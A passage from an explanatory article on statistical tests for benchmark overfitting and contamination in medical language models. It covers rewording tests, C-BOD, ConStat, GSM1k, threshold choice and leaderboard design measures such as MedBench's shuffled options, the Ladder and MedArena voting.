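The excess drop is 6.0 points. If the two models' changes are independent, its standard error is √(1.11² + 1.24²), or 1.66 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 9 points.

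But the changes are probably not independent, because both models answer the same questions. If an alteration makes one question ambiguous, both may get it wrong. Resampling whole questions is therefore better. A program draws 1,273 questions at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all four results for each question together. It calculates the excess drop, then repeats the draw and calculation thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. If the two models' changes had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would narrow to about 3.3 to 8.8 points.

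Related questions, such as several about one patient, should also stay together when resampling. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) shows the effect of such grouping on 100 pairs of programming tasks from ten software projects. For GPT-4.1, the gap between benchmark and control tasks was 10 points, with an interval from −3 to 23. Resampling whole projects first widened the interval to between −13 and 33.

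### An inflated gain or a damaged model?

The tuned model in the worked case is still 4 points ahead of its starting model on the altered questions. Its gain was inflated but not empty. Other results can look quite different, even with the same starting model:

| Tuned model, original and altered | Gain on original | Gain on altered | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 68% | +10 | +4 | 6 |
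| 80% and 60% | +10 | −4 | 14 |
| 70% and 58% | 0 | −6 | 6 |

With scores of 80% and 60%, tuning raised the leaderboard score but made the model worse on the altered questions. A hospital whose questions resembled the altered ones would do better with the starting model. MedGemma-4B showed this pattern when "none" was the correct option.

If the tuned model scores 70% on the original questions and 58% on the altered ones, the excess drop is the same as in the worked case. But here tuning lowered the altered score without raising the original one, so it did not inflate the model's leaderboard score. A test for overfitting should therefore require a gain on the original questions as well as an excess drop.

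### C-BOD: rewording without a starting model

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, proposed a simpler test that uses only a model's own drop. They call it C-BOD, short for Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector. A language model rewords the questions and leaves the answer options unchanged. The researchers then apply McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results:

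χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

C-BOD flags a model as overfitted when the value is above 3.84 (p < 0.05) and b is larger than c. In the worked case, the starting model's value is 76² / 204, or 28.3, so C-BOD would flag it before anyone had tuned it for medicine. The starting model might have memorised the questions in pretraining, but slightly harder wording in the altered questions would give the same result.

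On MMLU, C-BOD flagged 22 of 27 openly available models when Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded the questions and 20 when DeepSeek did. It also flagged all five GPT models. It probably flagged so many because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, which makes even tiny drops statistically significant. For example, it flagged an eight-billion-parameter Llama model whose score fell from 45.9% to 45.2%.

Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning by training Phi-4 further. When Claude reworded the questions, Phi-4's score fell 2.1 points and Phi-4-reasoning's fell 1.9. C-BOD flagged both models, but Phi-4-reasoning dropped about 0.2 points less than Phi-4, so this comparison shows no sign that the extra training caused overfitting.

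The study's headline figure, an average drop of 2.75%, is a fall relative to the original scores. Mistral-7B's 2.01% drop, for example, was a fall of 1.15 percentage points, from 57.48% to 56.33%. The 2.75% average covers only the models with significant drops, and the average for all 27 open models was 2.15%.

Some of the published results also contradict each other. Gemma-12B's accuracy rises slightly in the main table, yet the same row shows 320 fewer correct answers. The rows for Gemma-4B and Qwen2.5-7B have similar problems. In one published rewording, division by the reciprocal of a number became division by the number itself, which changes the mathematics. Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked all the rewordings with a language model and about 20% of the MMLU ones by hand, but evidently missed this error.

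### ConStat: when the starting model is unknown

Sometimes a developer doesn't say which model it started from, or that model is no longer available. ConStat, a method developed for general-purpose models (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), uses a group of other models for comparison instead.

Suppose a medical model of unknown origin scores 80% on the original MedQA questions and 68% on altered ones. A researcher could test 20 other models on both sets and fit a curve relating the two scores. If models with 68% on the altered questions typically score 74% on the originals, the medical model is 6 points above expectation:

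inflation = actual original score − original score expected from the altered score

This comparison also accounts for the fact that stronger models tend to lose more points, because the expected score depends on how well the model does. ConStat resamples both the questions and the comparison models, since a different group of models would give a different curve.

Dekoninck and colleagues compared original benchmarks with reworded questions, with newly generated questions of the same kind, and with other benchmarks for the same task. To check their method, ConStat, they trained versions of Llama 2 and Phi-2 on test questions from four general benchmarks. With reworded questions, ConStat detected 89.1% of the 46 models trained on the original wording. With newly generated questions, it detected 98.4% of 61 models, 15 of which were trained only on reworded test questions.

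These detection rates don't show how often ConStat would flag a clean model. The researchers also ran it on their 20 comparison models, which came from well-known developers. ConStat raised no flags with reworded questions, but five with new questions. Some of those flags may be correct, since Meta had itself reported contamination in one case. Without the full training data, nobody can say how many were false alarms.

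The comparison benchmark also has to suit the models. Phi-2 scored 39 points above expectation on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, when the comparison was a multiple-choice mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused this, because Phi-2 could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to answer the multiple-choice test with a single token.

ConStat can only measure inflation relative to the comparison models. If those models had all been trained on MedQA's test questions, a medical model also trained on them might look normal.

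### GSM1k: newly written questions

A model may remember a question well enough to answer a reworded version, so some researchers write new questions instead. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate GSM8K. The writers used no language models.

The hard part is matching the difficulty of the new problems to GSM8K's. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem that got conflicting answers. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. The researchers kept 1,205 of these to keep the answers about as large as GSM8K's.

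They then checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick out the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new ones did not seem harder.
- Two language models whose training data all dated from before 2021, and so could not have included GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

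The models tested in 2024 lost up to 8 points on the new problems. Drops were common in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. As in the worked case, its score was inflated, but it had much of the ability the test was meant to measure.

The drop is measured less precisely with new questions, because they have no originals to pair with and b and c can't be calculated. At 70% accuracy, the standard error of a GSM1k drop is about 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the starting model in the worked case. An 8-point drop is clearly more than chance, but a 3-point drop may not be.

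The study also tested whether models with larger drops assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions, a measure of how familiar the text was. The rank correlation was 0.36. The abstract labels this figure r², but the main text shows that it is the correlation itself, so familiarity accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ranks. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the text the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned the highest, yet their drops were similar.

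### What reworded questions miss

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured how much memorisation carries over to new wording. Opoku and Banahene trained four small general-purpose models on 100 test questions from GSM8K and left out another 100 for comparison. They repeated the training four times for each model. Relative to the questions left out, accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording the models had trained on and by 19 points on wording they had not seen.

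A test that compares scores on original and reworded questions would detect only the 6-point difference. It would miss about three quarters of the inflation, although this estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 50% to 113%. One model, StableLM, gained 18 points on the leaked wording and 21 on the new wording, so its drop would not have suggested any memorisation.

In multiple-choice tests, rewording only the question can leave even more memorisation undetected. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on leaked questions and answers raised StableLM's accuracy by 49 points on the original wording and by 51 points on versions with a reworded question but the same options. The model could still recognise the correct option's text. Rewording the options too cut the gain to about 20 points. C-BOD also leaves the options unchanged, so it could miss this kind of memorisation. A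 rewording test for MedQA should reword the options as well.

Training on reworded test questions creates the same problem. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that such training could raise a Llama 2 model's MMLU score from 54.8% to 85.9%, and that filters for matching text did not catch the reworded questions. If training inflates the original and altered scores equally, the excess drop is zero.

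This can happen without any attempt to cheat. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval programming test in a training set generated by a language model. A developer who asks a language model for medical practice questions could likewise receive close copies of MedQA questions.

A reanalysis of ConStat's data by Xiao and Cheng (2026), which Opoku and Banahene summarise, used a measure very close to the excess drop. It covered 74 versions of a Llama 2 model with known training data:

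| Training data | Drop beyond that of the clean starting model |
|---|---|
| Original test questions | 18.7 points |
| Reworded test questions | −9.1 points |
| Official training split only | −1.2 points |

The test worked well for models trained on the original test questions but failed to flag those trained on reworded ones. It also didn't flag models trained on the official training split, which is reassuring if the aim is to find leaked test questions, since that training is legitimate. But legitimate training can also teach exam habits that inflate a score, and many of those habits still work on reworded questions. To detect these habits, researchers need other changes, such as removing the answer options or using questions from a different exam.

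### Where to set the threshold

A reasonable minimum is that the interval for the excess drop should exclude zero. How large the excess drop must be then depends on the number of questions. These figures assume that answers change as often as in the worked case and that the two models' changes are independent:

| Questions | Smallest excess drop distinguishable from zero | True excess drop the test would detect 80% of the time |
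|---|---|---|
| 68 | 14.1 points | 20.1 points |
| 200 | 8.2 points | 11.7 points |
| 1,273 | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |

The 68 questions that Bedi and colleagues used would therefore be far too few to detect an excess drop like the one in the worked case.

A large test can make a trivial difference statistically significant, as C-BOD's results show, so significance alone isn't enough to flag a model. Legitimate tuning may also change how a model responds to altered questions, so researchers could tune the same starting model several times on medical data that contains no test questions, then measure the excess drop of each version. If the values ranged from −2 to 3 points, a threshold of 5 would be more defensible than one of 3. Researchers should choose the threshold before testing the suspect model, so they can't adjust it to get the answer they expect.

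Testing many models requires a stricter threshold. If 50 clean models each have a 5% chance of being falsely flagged, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 92%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 models each p-value must be below 0.001. The model in the worked case, with a p-value of about 0.0003, would still be flagged. But if the researchers also tried six alterations on every model, the 300 tests would lower the threshold to 0.00017, and the model would no longer be flagged.

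Dekoninck and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k/m. It then flags every model up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. This suits a first screening of a leaderboard, where a few false flags are tolerable if someone follows them up.

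### How to measure false alarms

The most direct way to evaluate a threshold for the score drop is to apply it to models whose training is known. Researchers can fine-tune some copies of a model on test questions and others only on legitimate medical data. The detection rate is the share of contaminated copies whose drop exceeds the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean copies whose drop exceeds it.

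A test's detection rate and false-alarm rate both matter because overfitted models may be uncommon. Suppose 10 of 100 models on a leaderboard are overfitted, and a test detects 89% of overfitted models but also flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 9 overfitted models and 4 or 5 clean ones, so about a third of its flags would be wrong. Measuring a low false-alarm rate also requires testing many clean models. If the test flags none of 40 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 7%.

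Opoku and Banahene show how hard it is to keep both false alarms and missed cases low. They wrote 100 questions that had never been public and measured how much rewording them affected scores. No model could have memorised these questions, so they can stand in for a clean starting model. In simulated tests, a strict rule that allowed for this ordinary effect of rewording flagged at most 0.4% of cases with no inflation. But with 200 benchmark questions, it detected a 10-point advantage on the published wording only 5% of the time for GSM8K and 11% for ARC. A simpler rule without the allowance detected it at least 96% of the time, but could not distinguish memorisation from harder wording.

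The deliberate training also has to raise the model's accuracy on the leaked questions. In one experiment, the leaked answers were option letters, but the scoring program compared the probabilities of the options' full text. The training lowered accuracy on those questions by 18 points, so the model could not be used to check the test. The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard also compares probabilities, so a similar mismatch could spoil a medical version of the experiment.

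*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes small models that researchers deliberately overfitted to public benchmarks, including MedQA. Their results show that a model can score well on a leaderboard without being useful elsewhere, but these models are very different from current medical models. A better check would be to overfit a model such as Gemma 3, since much of the interest is in models built from it.

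Nananukul and Kejriwal found that fewer than 4% of the questions in their medical sets were answered incorrectly by all 12 models, and that on most of these the models broadly agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Clinicians should review such questions before they are used to test for overfitting, because a model that had memorised a wrong key would gain points on the original versions.

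### Medical applications so far

Nobody seems to have calibrated a threshold for the excess drop on medical models yet, but some researchers have run related checks. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that scored 73.0% on 100 new physician-written questions and averaged 75.1% on public benchmarks. Its developers conclude that memorisation did not inflate its scores.

That conclusion is too strong because, with 100 questions, the margin of error is almost 9 points either way, so the true drop could be as large as 11 points. The new questions covered guideline updates from 2025 and may have differed in difficulty from the benchmarks. Testing the starting model on the same 100 questions would have helped account for this, though the sample would still be small.

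Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) instead used the date of each question in *LiveMedBench*. They collect new patient cases from online medical communities every week and have tested 38 models, 84% of which did worse on cases that appeared after their training data ended. The researchers say this confirms a widespread risk of contamination, but newer cases may also be harder or depend on newer medical knowledge. Testing models with different training cutoffs on the same cases would help to separate these explanations.

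Another approach is to check for training data directly, without altering the questions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested methods that use the probabilities a model gives to text. One method compares a set of possible training questions with questions the model has not seen. It correctly identified MedMCQA's training split for four of seven medical models, but missed MedQA's for all seven, including both versions of MedGemma. It did not wrongly flag either test split. Across all the paper's experiments, which also covered non-medical models, the methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases.

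### What to do after a flag

A flag is a reason to check the model further, but it is not enough to conclude that there was misconduct. Researchers could repeat the test, read some of the failed answers and try new questions that have never been public. They could also ask the developer what data the model was trained on and how many versions it compared. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace open information about training data.

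Even a correct flag doesn't show how the overfitting happened. In the GSM1k study, one of the most overfitted models gave the test questions a fairly low probability, which suggests it had not simply memorised them. The researchers think information about the solutions may have leaked through the program that scored its reasoning during training. By contrast, the Llemma models had a few GSM8K questions in their training data but showed little overfitting.

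A model that isn't flagged may still be overfitted. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, StableLM would have passed a rewording test even though the researchers had trained it on the actual test questions.

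## What would make overfitting to medical leaderboards pay less?

A test based on score drops can reveal an inflated score only after the model has entered a leaderboard. Organisers can also change the rules so that developers gain less from inflating their scores. Every such change has drawbacks, and developers who care mainly about rank can usually find a way around the new rules.

| Change | What it prevents | Main cost | What a developer could still do |
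|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the answers | Training on the answer key | Outsiders can't check the key | Submit answers from a stronger model or a person |
| Write new questions | Remembering old ones | Writing and reviewing time, and scores that are hard to compare between rounds | Train on the sources the questions come from |
| Hide altered versions | Relying on one wording or option order | Clinicians must check the alterations | Train on the same kinds of alteration |
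| Limit feedback on scores | Working out hidden answers from scores | Developers can't see small improvements | Open several accounts |
| Test the starting model too | Taking credit for the starting model's ability | Twice as many tests | Pick a starting model that does badly under the test conditions |

### Hidden answers and new questions

Hiding answers helps only if researchers use the hidden set. With MedMCQA, the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard uses the public validation split instead.

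BRIDGE, the leaderboard of 87 clinical text tasks, only partly hides its answers. According to its website (Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, 2025), the organisers publish the test inputs of the open datasets without the answers, and developers can send in their model's output for scoring. But the tasks and answers come from 59 existing datasets that researchers can download or request, so a determined developer could recover many of the answers. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked for contamination and found that most tasks did not appear to have been in the models' training data.

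*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, has stronger protection because it keeps the whole test set private and publishes only sample items. But this prevents outsiders from reproducing the results or finding mistakes in the answer key. Physicians could identify the probable errors in MedQA's key only because its questions and answers were public.

New questions stop a model from benefiting from questions it has memorized, but someone has to keep writing them. *LiveClin* (2026) describes a continuously updated clinical benchmark that people and AI write together. Its developers found this cheaper than using human authors alone, but the questions were also harder, which complicates comparisons with earlier rounds. The developers attribute the lower scores on newer material partly to contamination of the older material and partly to models' outdated knowledge, so only part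 of the drop reflects inflated scores.

Developers can also train on the sources of the new questions. Yan and colleagues collect cases from online medical communities, and a developer could collect older cases from the same places. Training on those cases might teach a model useful medicine, but also the habits of those communities.

### MedBench's shuffled options

MedBench, a Chinese medical leaderboard, combines hidden answers with altered questions. *MedBench* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a pool of 300,901 questions, from which the platform draws 8,913. Developers download the questions, run their models and upload the answers, and the platform scores them against a key it never releases. It draws a new sample every three months, but the questions aren't necessarily newly written, and eight of the 20 datasets in the pool were already public.

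The researchers acknowledge that developers can still cheat, because nobody supervises how they produce their answers. A developer could upload a stronger model's answers. Connecting the developer's model directly to the platform would allow some monitoring.

MedBench also moves the answer options around and gives credit only if a model is right in every order. The researchers compared this rule with ordinary scoring:

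| Model | Score with one order | Score when every order must be right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| PULSE (medical) | 48.8 | 20.2 |
| ChatGLM3 | 29.8 | 0 |
| BenTsao (medical) | 20.6 | 0 |
| BianQue2 (medical) | 3.1 | 0 |

The zero scores don't prove Liu and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker models depended on the order of the options, because a model that guesses among five options gets about 20% right in one order but only 0.03% right in all five. PULSE's result is better evidence. If PULSE could reliably answer 36% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score 48.8% with one order and about 36% under the strict rule. It actually scored 20.2% under that rule, which suggests that the order, or random variation in its answers, lowered its score further. The study did not include the base models from which the medical models were tuned, so the effect of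 medical tuning is unknown.

*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and robustness separately for ten leading MedBench models, tested between June and December 2024. Each multiple-choice question appeared five times, with the correct answer at A, B, C, D and E in turn. Accuracy is the share of these versions a model answered correctly, and robustness measures how often it gave the same answer whatever the order.

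| Type of question | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Safety and ethics | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Robustness can be higher than accuracy only if it counts consistently wrong answers. If both scores cover the same five versions, the models gave the same wrong answer every time on 8% to 13% of the knowledge questions. Their answers changed with the order on 21% of the safety and ethics questions. The number of knowledge questions is unclear, because the paper gives 3,703 as both the number of responses and the number of errors.

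Shuffling the answer options removes the benefit of memorising the right option's letter, but a model that has memorised that option's text can still find it. A model that always picked the longest option would have perfect robustness, so a ranking needs a measure such as ReAcc, which also requires correct answers.

In 2024, MedBench's program scored answers to open questions mainly by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a developer could gain points by imitating the references' wording. On a sample of 50 questions, all three doctors who compared the answers rated BianQue2 above BenTsao, but BenTsao scored higher on MedBench. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version that also covers AI agents and models that process images.

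### Limiting what scores reveal

Even if the answers stay hidden, a developer can learn about them from the scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with a yes/no test. An attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the combined sheet does better still. With 4,000 hidden answers, about 400 random sheets should be enough for the combined sheet to score roughly 57%, though it would still score about 50% on other questions.

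Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the developer's previous best:

published score = new score, if new score > previous best + step

published score = previous best, otherwise

In the practical version, the step is s/√n, where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two submissions. Suppose one submission of a medical model is right and the other wrong on 64 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. The step is then about eight questions, or 0.6 percentage points. A submission that answered only six more questions correctly would get no new score, so its developer could not build on that gain, whether it was luck or a real improvement.

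The Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly as (log k / n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions a developer makes and n is the number of test questions. Going from 20 submissions to 2,000 would multiply that error by about 1.4, compared with 10 on an ordinary leaderboard.

Even with the Ladder, the score of the best of many versions is still partly luck. Blum and Hardt prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable under any scoring rule, even if the developer fixes all the versions in advance. The Ladder also requires a secret answer key, so it can't protect MedQA, whose answers are public.

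Extra accounts also weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so the test would need to be about ten times as long if a developer had ten accounts.

Blum and Hardt tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm, but the competition had little overfitting to correct.

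### Publishing the starting model's score

A leaderboard could require every medical model to appear next to its starting model, with both tested under the same conditions. BRIDGE already makes such comparisons possible for some models. Wu, Gu and colleagues report these average scores without worked examples:

| Medical model | Its score | Starting model's score |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 40.8 | 39.9 |
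| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 20.2 | 29.0 |

MedGemma's lead could be due to chance (p = 0.12). HuatuoGPT-o1-72B was the highest-ranked medical model on the leaderboard in April 2026, in 15th place, but it scored slightly below the model it was built from, which its rank alone doesn't show.

The gap between a medical model and its starting model can depend heavily on the prompt. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, and OpenBioLLM-8B rose from 14.2 to 33.1. A developer could therefore pick a starting model that fails to follow the instructions, train it on the answer format and present the gain as medical progress. Testing both models with and without examples would make such a gain harder to pass off as medical progress.

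BRIDGE uses clinical text, which makes exam technique less valuable, but a developer could still fit a model to its datasets. About 1.28 million samples in those datasets are outside the test sets, and a model could learn from them how each dataset is labelled. For example, the leading model in April 2026, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0 on a medical coding task called Cantemist-Coding. Raising that score to 50 would add 0.57 points to its average, while only 0.05 points separated fourth place from fifth. The model would gain a real coding skill, but it would be of little use to a hospital that uses different codes.

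### Letting clinicians vote

MedArena works like Chatbot Arena, but its voters are clinicians who ask their own medical questions, so there is no fixed question set for models to memorise. By 1 November 2025, 357 users had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *MedArena*). Only about a third of their questions resembled the factual questions in sets such as MedQA.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating s and chooses the ratings that best explain the votes:

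probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

MedArena's organisers choose which models to include, and they include only commercially available ones. This prevents the private testing of many versions of a model that Singh and colleagues documented on Chatbot Arena. But MedArena has no specialised medical models, so its results can't be used to tell whether medical tuning helps.

Votes are also hard to collect. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025) reported more than 1,200 votes by late April 2025, about seven weeks after launch. It collected fewer than 400 more over the next six months. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the total averages about 24 votes per pair, and the leading models' confidence intervals overlap.

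Developers could try to win votes through presentation. Wu, Wu and colleagues added measures of style to the ranking formula and found that bold text was associated with more votes and lists with fewer. After this correction, the top model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, fell to third, although the ratings changed little overall (correlation of 0.96).

A style correction can't cover everything that makes an answer persuasive. The researchers warn that clinicians may prefer a convincing answer that is wrong. Clinicians gave reasons for only 153 votes, and they mentioned depth and detail more often than accuracy. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular with Chatbot Arena's users.

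### Training models to be consistent

Developers could also train models to give the same answer however a question is worded. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, tried this with three small general-purpose models and non-medical multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrased every question, giving three wordings including the original. Choi kept the questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in all eight option orders with only one or two of the three wordings.

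Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the models to restate each question and check that their answer stayed the same. Choi's consistency score, XParaCon, is −log₂ of the average standard deviation in accuracy across the three wordings. The table shows the score converted back to a standard deviation in percentage points, so lower values mean more consistent answers.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before → after | Spread before → after |
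|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but Llama's accuracy in mathematics fell by more than five points. Llama's large gains in consistency are also suspect because Choi had selected questions on which it was inconsistent, so almost any change to the model could have made it look more consistent on them. This problem doesn't affect the results for Mistral and Qwen, whose gains were smaller.

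Even those gains may not come entirely from the training. The trained models received a prompt with instructions to paraphrase the question and check their answer, while the original models received an ordinary prompt. Giving the original models the new prompt would have separated the effect of the training from that of the prompt.

RoParQ can't show whether such training builds general robustness, because the same two models wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing. A better experiment would train on paraphrases and test on another alteration, such as removing the options. Training on "none of the above" made Tam and colleagues' model choose that option too often, which is some reason to doubt that robustness would carry over. If a leaderboard always used the same alterations, developers could train for those alone. Organisers could change the alterations without notice, but clinicians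 would have to check each new kind of alteration.

### Reward training on chest X-rays

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) can raise a model's score on one medical benchmark while lowering it on another. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained MedGemma-4B to identify findings on chest X-rays. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 X-rays, using reasoning written by Gemini 2.5, then used RFT on another 1,000. The reward depended on how well the model's list of findings matched the official labels.

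They tested the model on X-rays from two other sources. CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, uses the same labelling scheme as the training data, while the set from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses a different one. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed findings against false alarms, weights every type of finding equally, and has a maximum of 1.

| Model | CheXpert | NIH |
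|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B (starting model) | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and RFT | 0.346 | 0.243 |

RFT raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Berger and colleagues conclude that RFT fitted the model to CheXpert's labelling scheme instead of improving its ability to interpret X-rays. But both percentages compare the final model with the SFT version. Compared with the original MedGemma, the final model was slightly worse on CheXpert and no different on NIH, so the full training did not inflate its benchmark score.

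The NIH test also covers only nine of CheXpert's 14 categories. On those nine, RFT raised the CheXpert average only from 0.264 to 0.274. Most of the 23% gain came from the other five, especially lung opacity, which rose from 0.161 to 0.743. RFT still lowered the NIH score, but the study used only 488 NIH images and reports no confidence intervals for these scores.

The researchers see the same problem in NV-Reason-CXR-3B, an Nvidia model that scored 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH. But Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model Nvidia started from, scored 0.228 and 0.062. Nvidia's training therefore brought large gains on both tests, though the gain on CheXpert was more than twice as large.

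Text models could have a similar problem, because RFT on exam questions also rewards agreement with one answer key in one format. But the X-ray tests changed the hospital, the images and the labelling scheme together, while an altered MedQA question keeps the same patient and disease. Results for text are also mixed: AlphaMed did badly outside multiple choice, but when Taveekitworachai and colleagues used RFT on the same exam questions, their model's open answers improved slightly. The X-ray study is a good reason to test medical text models on material from outside their training, but it doesn't show how they will do.
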